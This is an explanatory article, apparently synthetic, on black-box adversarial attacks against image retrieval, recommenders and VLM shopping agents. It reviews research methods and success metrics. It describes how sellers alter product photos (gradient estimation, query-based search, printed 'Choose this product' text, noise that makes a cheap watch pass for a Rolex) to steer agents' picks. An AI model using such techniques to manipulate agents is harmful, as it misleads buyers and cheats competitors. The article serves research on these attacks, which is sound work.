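# Black-box attacks on image retrieval and ranking in multimodal agents

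## How an agent picks an item by its image

Software increasingly chooses among items using images such as product photos, property listings, scanned documents and on-screen buttons. It usually does this with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and responds with text or actions. A multimodal agent is a program that uses a VLM to click, buy or answer on a person's behalf. Anyone who supplies one of the images has some influence over what the agent picks. In a black-box attack, someone who can alter an item tries to steer that choice while seeing at most the system's outputs.

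As a running example, a user asks a shopping agent for a watch. The agent searches a marketplace, gets a page of several listings, each with a photo, title, price and star rating, and puts one watch in the cart. The seller of one of those watches controls only that listing.

What a seller can gain by changing a listing's photo depends on how the system uses photos. An explicit ranking layer converts each photo into numbers, scores it against the request and sorts the listings by score. In an implicit one, a vision-language model (VLM) looks at the page and names or clicks a listing, without computing a similarity score for any of them.

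### Embeddings and CLIP

The explicit design rests on encoders. An encoder is a neural network that converts an image or a text into a list of numbers of fixed length, its embedding. The individual numbers mean little. What matters is direction: if one treats each embedding as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a good encoder points similar things the same way. Cosine similarity measures this. For two embeddings a and b it is

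cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To compare a typed request with a photo, a model must map both into the same vector space. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) made this practical at scale. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The encoders learned to match each image in a batch with its caption. This is an easier task than predicting the exact words of each caption, which the researchers had tried first and found slow to learn.

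Training goes as follows. Take N image–caption pairs, embed all of them, and compute the cosine for every one of the N × N possible pairings. Then adjust both encoders so that the N true pairs get higher cosines and the N² − N false ones get lower cosines. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each training step set about 33,000 true pairings against more than a billion false ones. To turn this into a loss, the training code multiplies the cosines by a scale factor s and puts them through a softmax, a function that converts any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. For image i, the share that goes to caption j is

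exp(s · cos(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(i, k)),

and the loss is low when the true caption has nearly all of it. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from captions to images. The scale s is itself learned. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that.

SigLIP, one successor to CLIP, replaces the softmax in the loss with a sigmoid, which scores each image–text pair on its own (*Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy*, 2026). In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) improved the SigLIP family both for image–text retrieval and as a source of visual features for VLMs.

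### Similarity search, with an example

A retriever uses these encoders to embed every item in a collection in advance. When a query arrives, the retriever embeds it and returns the k items with the highest cosine similarity to it, the "top k". For a large collection, it uses approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds nearly all of the closest embeddings without checking every one.

Suppose the marketplace holds only three watches, and their cosines with the query "a watch for everyday use" are 0.31, 0.29 and 0.24. (Values this low are normal for CLIP, even when caption and photo match well.) Multiplying by 100 gives scores of 31, 29 and 24, which the softmax converts to a probability of about 88% for the first watch. Now suppose the second seller alters their photo and its cosine rises to 0.33.

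| Watch | Cosine before | Softmax share before | Cosine after | Softmax share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.31 | 88% | 0.31 | 12% |
| Second | 0.29 | 12% | 0.33 | 88% |
| Third | 0.24 | under 0.1% | 0.24 | under 0.1% |

A change of 0.04 in one cosine has swapped the top two watches. The large gaps between the percentages come from the factor of 100. With a factor of 10, the original cosines would give 43%, 35% and 21%, in the same order. A retriever uses only the order. If it returns two watches, they are the same two before and after the change, and the seller's watch only moves up one place. If it returns one, the change gets the seller's watch returned instead of the one that was first.

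The percentages show how CLIP's scores for the watches compare with one another. They don't measure how often an agent would buy each watch, because a system that always takes the highest score would pick the 88% watch every time.

### What follows the retriever

Real systems usually filter or reorder the first list of search results. *Graded-Relevance Composed Multimodal Retrieval for E-commerce Visual Search at Scale* (Gupta, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes the visual search that Walmart runs on part of its traffic, over a catalogue of hundreds of millions of items. The system encodes each item's photo and title into one embedding, stored as 256 numbers. The same encoder processes a customer's photo and any accompanying text, such as a request for a different colour. Nearest-neighbour search then returns the candidates, and an existing text-based reranker sets their final order.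 The system in *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) starts from the item that a shopper is viewing. It searches on 128-number embeddings from a fine-tuned SigLIP encoder, removes candidates whose price is far from that item's, and reorders the rest by category. In both systems, an item whose image puts it near the top of the first list can still lose that position at the next stage.

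The second stage exists because similarity search is better at finding a set of likely items than at picking the right one. In *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (2026), a SigLIP 2 encoder ranked the correct product in the top five 94.5% of the time, but ranked it first 17.5 percentage points less often. Variants of the same product have similar embeddings, which in one representative case lay within a cone of about 4 degrees. When candidates are that close, a small shift in one embedding is enough to reorder them.

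A reranker can process each item more thoroughly because it handles only a short list. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released an embedding model and a matching reranker in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*. The embedding model processes the query and item separately and compares the results by cosine similarity. The reranker processes the query and one item together and answers whether the item meets the request. Its score is the probability of "yes" against "no". Both models are built on a VLM, as is the Walmart encoder, which has its text-generating part removed. Using a VLM does not make a design implicit, and both Qwen designs are explicit because they give every item a score and sort by it.

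### When no score exists

In the watch case, the marketplace's search engine may well work this way, but the agent's choice from the resulting page is a separate step. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) isolates this step in a mock shop. The agent takes a screenshot of eight listings in two rows of four. The VLM receives the screenshot with an instruction to choose a good product for a typical person, explains its reasoning and calls a function that adds one item to the cart. In the fitness watch category, one of eight tested, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time.

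These figures are selection rates from many trials in which the researchers shuffled the listings' positions. They then fitted a statistical model to the counts, in which each listing has a utility U and the probability of choosing listing j is exp(U_j) / Σₖ exp(U_k). This softmax differs from CLIP's because the researchers inferred U afterwards from observed purchases. U includes the price, the rating, the number of reviews, any "Sponsored" tag and the position on the page. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a listing in the top row about 3.4 times as often as an identical one directly below it. The effect of column differed between models, and telling a model to ignore position did not remove the position effect.

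Those three models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash choose from images of shelves on which each product was labelled with a letter. The models could find the product that met a stated need, and their preferences held up when the camera angle changed. But they also favoured positions near the top of the image and the letter A, which multiplied the odds of selection by up to 8.8. When the experimenters painted the products grey to remove any reason to prefer one, Qwen3.8-Flash still chose the first letter 45.3% of the time, compared with the 9.0% expected from an even spread. The cosine similarity between a photo and a request does not capture these biases. Testing whether an altered photo changed an agent's choices therefore requires comparing selection rates for the same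 item before and after the alteration, with positions and labels shuffled.

Some systems fall between the two designs. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, study a VLM that receives a query and ten products, each with an image and a description, and writes the full ranking as text. An attacker can target this ranking, but it is not based on similarity scores.

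Attack research sometimes fails to distinguish models that rank images by similarity from models that generate text. *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) attacks agents that must select one image out of several by raising the target image's CLIP similarity to a flattering text. It justifies this by saying that most modern models, including CLIP and Flamingo, rank images by similarity to the prompt. CLIP does, but Flamingo generates text, as do the LLaVA, Gemma 3 and Mistral 3.1 models on which *TRAP* tests the attack. A higher CLIP similarity may still make such a model more likely to pick the image, but only trials on that model can show whether it does.

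### How VLMs take in images

The bet is plausible because many VLMs contain CLIP's image encoder or a similar one. LLaVA-1.5, an influential open model, joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model through a small two-layer network. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer model with the same basic design. Its developers started from published SigLIP 2 weights, trained the encoder further on images of varying resolution, and added a small network that merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, the unit of input to a language model. They later trained all the parts together.

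CLIP reduces an image to one embedding, whereas the VLM's language model receives a long sequence of tokens, each tied to a patch of the image, and can attend to a price in one corner and a strap in another. Unlike CLIP, the VLM also uses an encoder that joint training has changed from its published version. An encoder's quality on its own therefore only moderately predicts how well the VLM built on it will perform. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 70 encoders with three language models and found that standard image-only tests of the encoder correlated with the finished model's performance at roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

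Some recent models don't use a vision encoder from an existing family. Kimi K3's developers trained its vision encoder from scratch along with the rest of the model. Most Gemma 4 models have an encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), but the 12B version has none. That version and Thinking Machines' Inkling project raw patches of pixels straight into the language model. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes them as the first large open-weight models to handle text, audio and images without encoders.

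Studies disagree somewhat about how much a VLM loses without a CLIP-type encoder. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) found that a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder mainly helped small models use an image's layout, especially to read text. Seeing a document raised accuracy on the digits in answers from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without it. That difference is large for an agent that has to read a watch's price and rating from a screenshot. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained for much longer and found that an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one for the same total compute, though models with no encoder still trailed. Pretrained weights probably give a head start that long training makes up. Ge and colleagues also found that Gemma 4 12B comes close to recent encoder-based models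 in its use of layout. A VLM can therefore read a shop page well without using CLIP's weights, which bears on how well an attack computed on CLIP will transfer to it.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer, but so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, use a budget of 8/255 in their tests on image classifiers, so no colour value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

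Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to spend that budget. It repeats one step: compute how the attacker's loss would change with each pixel value, nudge every value by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and pull back any value that has left the budget. In symbols,

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ))),

where x is the image, α the size of the nudge, L the loss and Π the pulling back.

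The two designs also use different losses. The second watch seller, facing a similarity search, can set L to 1 minus the cosine between the photo and the query, so that each step moves the photo's embedding towards that of the query. A VLM that writes its answer has no such cosine, so Du and colleagues use the model's probability of writing the ranking that the attacker wants. They also replace the hard budget with penalties on large or abrupt changes, which weigh more heavily on the product than on its background. Both calculations need the gradient of some model, and therefore its weights. A seller who cannot obtain the marketplace's model or the agent's has to compute the gradient on a public substitute, or estimate a useful direction from the system's answers.

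## What the attacker can see and change, and what counts as success

The watch seller chooses what to do next based on what the marketplace or the agent lets them observe. Black-box access can mean that the seller sees an exact similarity score after every change of photo, or that they never learn whether an agent saw the listing.

### What the attacker sees

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by their assumptions. Some attackers can test inputs on the victim system before choosing one, and others cannot. When testing is possible, the system may return its confidence in every class, its confidence in the top few classes, or only the top label. With an agent that picks items, the attacker may likewise see a score, a ranked list, only the final choice, or nothing.

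Scores are the most useful to an attacker. If a small edit moves the photo's cosine from 0.290 to 0.291, the seller knows after one trial that the edit helped. A ranked list doesn't show that progress until the item changes place. In the earlier example, the second watch's cosine had to rise from 0.29 to above 0.31 before that happened. If an item ranks too low to appear in the list, its seller gets no signal.

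The final choice is even harder to learn from, because a VLM's choices vary from run to run. Suppose an agent buys the watch in 20% of trials and a new photo would raise that to 25%. After 100 trials with each photo, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so chance could easily hide or mimic the improvement. The seller needs about 550 trials per photo for a 5-point difference to equal two standard errors. Suya and colleagues point out that fees, rate limits and the fear of arousing suspicion can limit the number of trials.

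Published attacks that get more feedback are not always stronger, though the extra information should help. When Suya and colleagues built the best attack yet for a system that returns its top few confidences, it still did worse than existing attacks that see only the winning label, probably because researchers had worked much harder on the label-only case. Suya and colleagues also found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had less access. In one such case, they gave the older attack surrogate models, and the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

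### What the attacker can change, and what they know

Most attacks on agents alter the attacker's own image. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (PRAC), Seip and Hein (2026) built a test shop with five products in a row, where the attacker's photo covers 6.7% of the screenshot. A seller can usually edit the text of a listing too. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) present Cross-Modal Preference Steering (CPS), an attack that alters both the image and the text.

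An attacker may instead alter the query, which in visual search can itself be a photo. The attacker must first get the altered picture to the user, and it then affects only that user's searches. Someone who can add an entry to a collection, such as a page to a document store, has more freedom than a seller retouching a photo, because the new image doesn't have to resemble an original. Attackers can also sabotage a competitor by altering a picture of its product, as in one test in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but this requires control over someone else's image, which a seller doesn't normally have.

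PRAC's experiments measure how much some of the attacker's knowledge matters. The attack draws the model's attention towards one photo, which is optimized on a simulated shopping session. Four different wordings of the user's request changed the selection rate by about one point at most. Leaving the agent's earlier browsing steps out of the optimization lowered the rate by 13 to 26 points on one model, Qwen3-VL. A rival attack, which targets the agent's written answer, lost about 80% of its selection rate when Seip and Hein optimized it for a single slot and then tested it in all five. So a seller doesn't need the buyer's exact words, but has to prepare for every slot and gains a lot from knowing how the agent reached the page.

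*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) assumes the attacker knows more about the page. Its attack, PriceBlind, pushes the agent to click at particular coordinates, so the attacker needs either the screenshot or a page template stable enough to show where the item will appear.

### The labels in the literature

Researchers use these terms loosely, and "grey-box" has at least three meanings. Seip and Hein use it for an attacker who has the open model from which the victim was fine-tuned, but not the fine-tuned copy. Qian and Kang use it for an attacker who computes the attack on public models and then uses it on a commercial one, which most researchers would call a black-box transfer attack. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of defences, the grey-box attacker knows the victim VLM and the task, but not the defence in front of the model.

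| Attack | Authors' label | What the attacker sees of the victim | What they change | What they know of the request and page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP, by Kang and colleagues | Black-box | Its choices, while building the attack | Own image | The competing images |
| CPS, by Jiang and colleagues | Black-box | Its final answers | Own image and text | Users' requests |
| MGEO, by Du and colleagues | White-box, with surrogates proposed for real use | Weights and gradients | Own image and text | The request and the competing products |
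| PRAC, by Seip and Hein | White-box; grey-box for fine-tuned copies | Weights and gradients, of the victim or its parent model | Own image | The page's grid and the type of product, but not the slot or the competitors |
| PriceBlind, by Qian and Kang | White-box; "grey-box" against commercial models | Weights and gradients, of the victim or of surrogates only | Own image | The request and the item's place on the screen |
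| The attack in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* | "Grey-box" | The VLM, but not its defence | The photo of one wrong product | The task |

TRAP is black-box only in the narrow sense that the attacker never accesses the victim model's weights. After each round of editing, the published algorithm shows the victim the new image beside its competitors, estimates how often the victim picks it, and keeps the best version so far. With up to 20 rounds and 100 trials per round, the attacker can observe up to 2,000 choices for one image. TRAP is therefore a query-based attack that tests images against the actual competitors, which a seller can't do without knowing which listings will appear beside their own.

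CPS is closer to what a seller could do, with two qualifications. Jiang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker knows users' requests in advance, but their own attacker can observe those requests. They also used Qwen2.5-VL's internal probabilities to choose which ideas to plant in the images, then included the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL among the models they attacked. They identify the model they probed as the 32-billion-parameter version in the main text but the 7-billion-parameter version in the appendix. Either way, the result on Qwen isn't fully black-box. The results on GPT-4.1 and Pixtral don't have this problem.

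In *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization* (MGEO), Du and colleagues acknowledge that they have white-box access and say a real attacker would use similar public models in place of the hidden ranker. But all their experiments run on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same model that supplies the gradients. These experiments show how much an attacker with white-box access can change that model's rankings, but not how well the attack would work on another model.

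The gap between those two situations can be very large. PRAC raised the average selection rate on four open models from 20.7% to 83.7%. Seip and Hein optimized a photo jointly on three open models and then tested it on two small commercial ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stayed within about 4 points of its clean rate, and GPT-5.4-nano chose the altered product slightly less often than the original. PriceBlind transferred to commercial models, but its attacker also knew the layout. Qian and Kang acknowledge that this is more than a merchant who only uploads a photo would know.

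### Four measures of success

The most direct measure is the selection rate, the share of trials in which the agent picks the target. Jiang and colleagues call it the preference manipulation rate, and Seip and Hein call it the selection success rate. It applies only after the item has reached the page. If an agent picks a photo 80% of the time when it sees it, but the photo reaches the page in only 10% of searches, the agent picks it in 8% of searches.

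The measured success rate depends on which runs are counted. Agents sometimes scroll on, click a filter or give an answer that nobody can interpret, and Seip and Hein exclude these runs. They are rare for most models, but for EvoCUA under one type of prompt they made up 38.4% of clean runs and 30.0% of attacked ones. Among the remaining runs, the rate at which the agent chose the target rose from 21.3% to 70.6%. If every excluded clean run had ended in choosing the target and no excluded attacked run had, the rates would be 50.9% and 51.0%, and the attack would have had almost no effect. That extreme is unlikely, and the same calculation for EvoCUA under the other prompts still leaves a gain of at least 26.9 points.

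The definition of attack success rate varies between papers. For PriceBlind, it is the share of shopping scenarios in which the agent picks the overpriced target. For TRAP, it is the share of images that the victim picks in more than 1/n of trials, where n is the number of candidates, so an image picked in 26 of 100 four-way trials counts as a full success. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* counts an attack as successful in the shopping task if the agent picks the target, and in a separate question-answering task if answer accuracy drops.

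When the system outputs a full ranking, researchers can measure rank change, which is the position after the attack minus the position before, so a negative number means promotion. Du and colleagues attack each product in a list in turn and average the results. In a list of ten the average starting position is 5.5, so an attack that always reached first place would score −4.5. MGEO's −2.25 is half of that. The average counts a climb from tenth to eighth the same as one from third to first, although only the climb to first would matter to an agent that buys the top result.

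Retrieval success is the share of queries for which the target appears among the top k results. It depends heavily on k and on the size of the collection, since reaching the top five is much easier among eight items than among a million. An entry that the attacker has added has no earlier version to compare with, so the natural comparison is an ordinary new entry on the same subject.

### Clean baselines and shuffled positions

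These numbers mean little unless we know how often the agent would choose the promoted item without an attack. Papers often use 1/N as the benchmark, the rate at which a random choice would pick each of N items on a page, but the agent's actual rate can be very different. In PriceBlind, each scenario has two products, and the attack promotes the expensive one when the user has asked for the cheap one. A random choice would pick the expensive product 50% of the time, but unattacked agents chose it in only 2% to 4% of scenarios.

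Comparing an attack with chance instead of the clean rate can also understate its effect. Jiang and colleagues show eight items per page and compare their main results with a chance rate of 12.5%. In a separate test where they altered only the images, they also measured the clean rates. The attack raised the rate from 11.8% to 18.8% on GPT-4.1 and from 6.5% to 25.3% on Qwen2.5-VL. Measured against chance, the gain on Qwen would be about 13 points instead of 19. An older attack in the same test raised the rate on GPT-4.1 slightly, from 7.1% to 8.2%, which is still below chance. Jiang and colleagues attribute Qwen's greater susceptibility to differences in architecture, but it may also be because they tuned the attack on a Qwen model.

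A clean average close to 1/N can hide strong preferences. PRAC's clean average was 20.7% with five products on the page, but individual products ranged from consistently favoured to consistently passed over, and these differences cancelled out. Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL reached 20% for a different reason. When the prompt asked for an action without written reasoning, position accounted for 97% of the variation in Qwen3-VL's choices and 100% in Kimi-VL's, and both models mostly took the first product. Seip and Hein had placed every product in every slot equally often, so each product scored about 20% regardless of the quality of its photo.

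Without that rotation, the results could not have shown whether an attack worked, because Kimi-VL would have chosen a target that always stood first even before anyone altered it. Position bias can also hide an attack's effect. With the words "Choose this product" printed across the target's photo, Kimi-VL under the same prompts still chose the target exactly 20% of the time, because it kept picking the first slot.

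Results also depend on the target product. Seip and Hein found that their attack reached a higher rate on products whose clean photos the model chose more often. A test on such products will therefore make an attack look more effective than it would on others.

Shuffling averages position effects away. The shelf study by Kim and colleagues goes further and measures them. The researchers move every product through all 12 positions on a shelf and vary the order of the letter labels independently. They then fit the same kind of choice model as Allouah and colleagues, but split each option's utility into three parts:

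U = α_label + γ_position + δ_product.

An attack on a photo should raise δ, the only one of the three that reflects the product. A rise in the overall selection rate could come from any of them.

The other two terms are large. For Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash, the odds of selecting a product were 1.9 to 3.3 times as high on the top shelf as on the bottom one, compared with about 1.1 times for people choosing from photographs of shelves. When Kim and colleagues turned the image upside down, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash switched to the physical bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the picture. An attack that raises a product's chance of selection from 20% to 50% multiplies its odds by four. For GPT-6 Luna, the letter A multiplied the odds by more than eight.

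These biases matter most when the options are about equally good. When only one product met a specific need, the same three models chose it on 90% to 96% of shelves, regardless of its position. In most attack experiments, however, several products meet the need. Seip and Hein, for instance, leave out prices and show only products that fit the request. This isolates the effect of the photo, but it also gives the agent little reason to choose a different product.

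### When does good photography become manipulation?

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) used an image-editing model to change the lighting, background or composition of pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates, with instructions to keep the subject the same. A VLM compared the versions in pairs, and its comments guided each new round of edits. Nine leading VLMs chose the edited pictures significantly more often. The edits also shifted choices among 154 human participants.

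Cherep and colleagues say their image edits are not adversarial perturbations, but the procedure closely resembles a query-based attack. They alter the image, observe what a model chooses, and keep the changes that work. If the procedure doesn't distinguish manipulation from presentation, the distinction has to depend on the result. One could ask whether the change deceives the buyer, exploits a quirk of the model that wouldn't influence a person, or is hidden from people who look at the listing, though the answers to these questions often differ.

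| Change to the listing | Deceives the buyer? | Exploits the model? | Hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real watch in better light | No | Not if people like it more too | No |
| A hotel room with furniture it doesn't have | Yes | Not if people fall for it too | Yes |
| Invisible noise that makes a cheap watch register as a Rolex | Yes, through the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Invisible noise that draws attention to a suitable watch | Not about the watch | Yes | Yes |
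| "Choose this product" printed on the photo | No | Yes | No |

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altering the photo of a cheaper watch to match the embedding of a $10,000 Rolex Submariner made every tested model switch to recommending the cheaper watch. A person would still see the cheaper watch in the photo, but the model's advice is based on a false identification.

An edit can keep the subject of an image "the same" and still mislead. Cherep and colleagues allow changes to props and colours, which are decoration around a watch but part of what the guest is paying for in a hotel room.

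PRAC is the case of the suitable watch, where deception is too narrow a test. The photo shows the real product, and the buyer gets something that fits the request. The attack mainly hurts the other sellers. But the buyer asked the agent to choose among the five watches, and the attacker made that choice instead.

Secrecy fails as a test of whether a change to an image is an attack. It would exclude the printed command, which Seip and Hein also leave out of their threat model, though their reason is that shoppers would notice it. It would also count much ordinary retouching as an attack, because sellers rarely disclose it.

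The remaining criterion is exploitation, which an experiment can check by showing the same pair of photos to people and to models and measuring whether the models' choices shift much more. This test is imperfect too. A seller who pays for the top slot on a page gains far more from some VLMs than from human shoppers, but few people would call that an attack. The test also misses lies that fool people and models equally, so deception still has to count separately.

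Ordinary improvements to a product listing can serve as a second baseline. Du and colleagues had commercial AI models polish each product's description and photo, as a seller might, without optimizing against the ranker. This moved products up by an average of 0.30 places in a list of ten, while their attack on the image alone moved them up by 1.30.

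## Attacks that learn from the system's outputs

A seller without the model's weights can't compute a gradient but can sometimes estimate one by making small random changes to the photo, observing how the output responds to each, and averaging the responses into a direction. How well this works depends mostly on how precisely the output reflects small changes.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

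Let S(x) be the score that the system gives photo x, such as its cosine with the query. The attacker draws q random patterns u₁ to u_q, each the size of the photo, adds a small multiple σ of each one to the photo in turn, and computes

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [(S(x + σuᵢ) − S(x)) / σ] · uᵢ.

This is a finite-difference estimator. The part in square brackets is the rate at which the score rises along pattern uᵢ. Multiplying this rate by the pattern attributes the rise to the pixels, with a positive sign for those that went up and a negative sign for those that went down. A single pattern mixes the effects of all the pixels, but averaging over many patterns cancels most of the mixing.

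Suppose a photo has only two pixels and a score of 0.290. Brightening the first pixel by one unit adds 0.002 to the score, and brightening the second subtracts 0.001, but the seller doesn't know this. The seller brightens both by one unit, and the score rises to 0.291. The seller then goes back to the original photo, brightens the first pixel by one unit and darkens the second by one unit, and the score rises to 0.293.

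| Pattern u | Rise in score | Rise × pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.001 | (0.001, 0.001) |
| (1, −1) | 0.003 | (0.003, −0.003) |
| Average | | (0.002, −0.001) |

The average equals the hidden gradient. After the first trial alone, the seller would have brightened both pixels, which is wrong for the second pixel.

Two well-chosen trials are enough to estimate the gradient for two pixels, but a colour photo of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a few dozen random patterns give only a rough direction. Attackers therefore try to search a smaller space. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched over patterns of only 32 × 32 pixels in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, and their attack did much worse without this reduction. Other methods don't estimate the gradient. A random search, for example, makes a change and keeps it only if the score improves.

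### Why ranked lists are harder to learn from

A seller who sees only ranks can't detect progress until the item changes place. If none of the trial changes moves the item, every difference in the estimator is zero, and so is the average. Larger trial changes are more likely to move the item, but the seller learns less from them about which small change would help.

Real systems also return only the top of the list. Zhou and colleagues measured how much this matters for an attacker who alters a search photo so that the top results appear in a chosen order. Their method uses the order of pairs of results instead of scores. A pair counts +1 if it is in the desired order, and −1 if it isn't or if either item is missing from the returned list. The attacker tries to raise the average. In tests on product photos, the attacker had five results to reorder, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 1,000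 queries. An unaltered photo would put 50% of pairs in the desired order. Their most robust search method raised this to 64% when the system returned the top 50 results, but only to 58% when it returned the top five.

For another of their methods, raising the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 16/255 helped when the whole ranking was visible, but wiped out nearly all of the gain when only five results were visible, because the chosen items fell off the list. The attack also got harder as the number of items grew. On Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, an attack using 100 queries per photo put about 73% of pairs in the intended order for five items and 58% for ten, but had no effect for 25.

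### QAIR and the 98% result

*QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) addresses the flat signal with a loss that changes more often. The attacker submits a photo as a search query, sees the top k results without scores, and tries to alter the photo until none of the original results comes back.

The obvious loss is the number of original results that are still in the top k, but this stays the same when results only trade places. QAIR instead gives each place i in the list a weight,

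ωᵢ = (2^(k−i) − 1) / Σⱼ (2^(k−j) − 1),

and multiplies each original result's old weight by the weight of its new place, or by zero if it has gone. The loss is the sum of these products. For k = 3, the weights are 3/4, 1/4 and 0, which gives the following losses for an original list of A, B, C:

| Results after the change | Original results left | QAIR's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 0.625 |
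| C, B, A | 3 | 0.0625 |
| A, new, new | 1 | 0.5625 |
| C, new, new | 1 | 0 |

The loss in the last row is zero even though C is still there, because the formula gives last place no weight. This matters little with the 16 or 100 results that Li and colleagues used.

Even this loss changes only when the list changes, so if a trial has no effect, the algorithm doubles the size of the next one. It takes its trial directions from a surrogate model instead of drawing them at random. To train the surrogate, Li and colleagues sent the victim 1,111 queries and taught their own model to imitate the rankings it returned. On a set of product photos, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with random directions and the simple count, 84% with surrogate directions and the simple count, and 90% with surrogate directions and the rank weights. On a set of bird photos, the three figures were 1%, 37% and 69%.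 The attack on product photos took 35 queries per photo on average, excluding the 1,111 queries used to train the surrogate, which Li and colleagues spread over all their test photos.

Li and colleagues' best-known result is from Bing Visual Search, where their attack succeeded on 98% of 1,000 photos with 33 queries on average. They used a ready-made public model as the surrogate and allowed changes of up to about 25/255 of the colour scale, about three times the common budget of 8/255. An attack counted as successful if it replaced all of the first 100 results, but Bing's collection was so large that the replacements sometimes still matched the photo. They warned that some altered photos might stop working within days as Bing updated its engine, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

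QAIR is also weak evidence about the watch seller's chances, because it solves a different and easier problem. Its attacker controls the query and wants to spoil the results, so almost any move away from the original neighbourhood works. The seller has to move a photo closer to queries that other people write and rank it above particular competitors. The seller also has to change the catalogue for every trial, whereas QAIR's attacker only has to search again.

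Attacks on text search still use similar losses. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) describes one that swaps words in a query for synonyms and keeps each swap that pushes the original results down the list. This attack also worsens a query's results rather than promoting an item.

### Promoting an item by its photo

*A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem a seller actually faces, which is attacking a recommender. The recommender uses purchase histories and 2,048 numbers that ResNet-50, a public image classifier, extracts from each product photo to predict how much each user will like each item. The user's tastes take the place of the query. To see a given user's recommendations, the seller opens an account and copies that user's purchase history. Depending on the setting, the seller then sees the item's predicted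 score, its place in the full ranking, or its place only when it is in the top 1%.

The seller also knows which image encoder the recommender uses. That makes this grey-box access, although Cohen and colleagues call it black-box. The assumption is what makes the attack affordable. If f stands for the 2,048 image features, the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

∂S/∂x = (∂S/∂f) · (∂f/∂x).

The seller can use a private copy of ResNet-50 to compute the second factor, the effect of the pixels on the features. The seller then has to estimate only the first factor from the recommender's outputs, which reduces the number of unknowns from 150,528 to 2,048.

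To estimate that factor, the seller uploads 32 slightly different versions of the photo, records how much each one changes the score (Δs), and uses the private copy to measure how much each one changes the features (ΔF). This gives 32 linear equations, ΔF · g = Δs, where g is the unknown gradient. Many values of g fit, and the attack takes the smallest. It then moves every pixel by at most one unit in the direction that g implies, and repeats this process up to 20 times, for a total of up to 640 uploads. Using 2,048 versions per step would determine a unique g, but the attack failed completely with that many. Cohen and colleagues suspect that such a solution fits one random set of versions too closely.

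When the seller sees only a rank r among N items, the attack uses 1 − r/N as the score. The table shows how often the promoted item reached a user's top 20 across 100 random user-item pairs. Before the attack, it almost never did.

| What the seller sees | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 91% | 60% |
| Scores | 58% | 27% |
| Full ranking | 53% | 27% |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

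Using the full ranking worked about as well as using the scores, which seems to contradict the problem of flat lists. This is likely because the ranking contained 455,412 clothing items, so even a tiny change in score probably moved an item past some of its neighbours. A page of ten listings would show far fewer of these changes.

The attack also worked on electronics, though less often. Photos improved the recommender's accuracy by only 2% for electronics, compared with 23% for clothing. The 50% for a seller who sees only the top 1% is odd, since this seller has less information than the ones above. This version of the attack uses extra fake accounts to bring the item into view, which may have helped. It reached only 20% on a second recommender, so the 50% is probably weak evidence.

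These results are also for one user at a time. When the seller targeted all users and saw only the top 1%, the item got into the top 20 for about 1.6% of users. Replacing the photo with that of the most popular item in the category moved items up by thousands of places on average, but almost never to the top of anyone's list.

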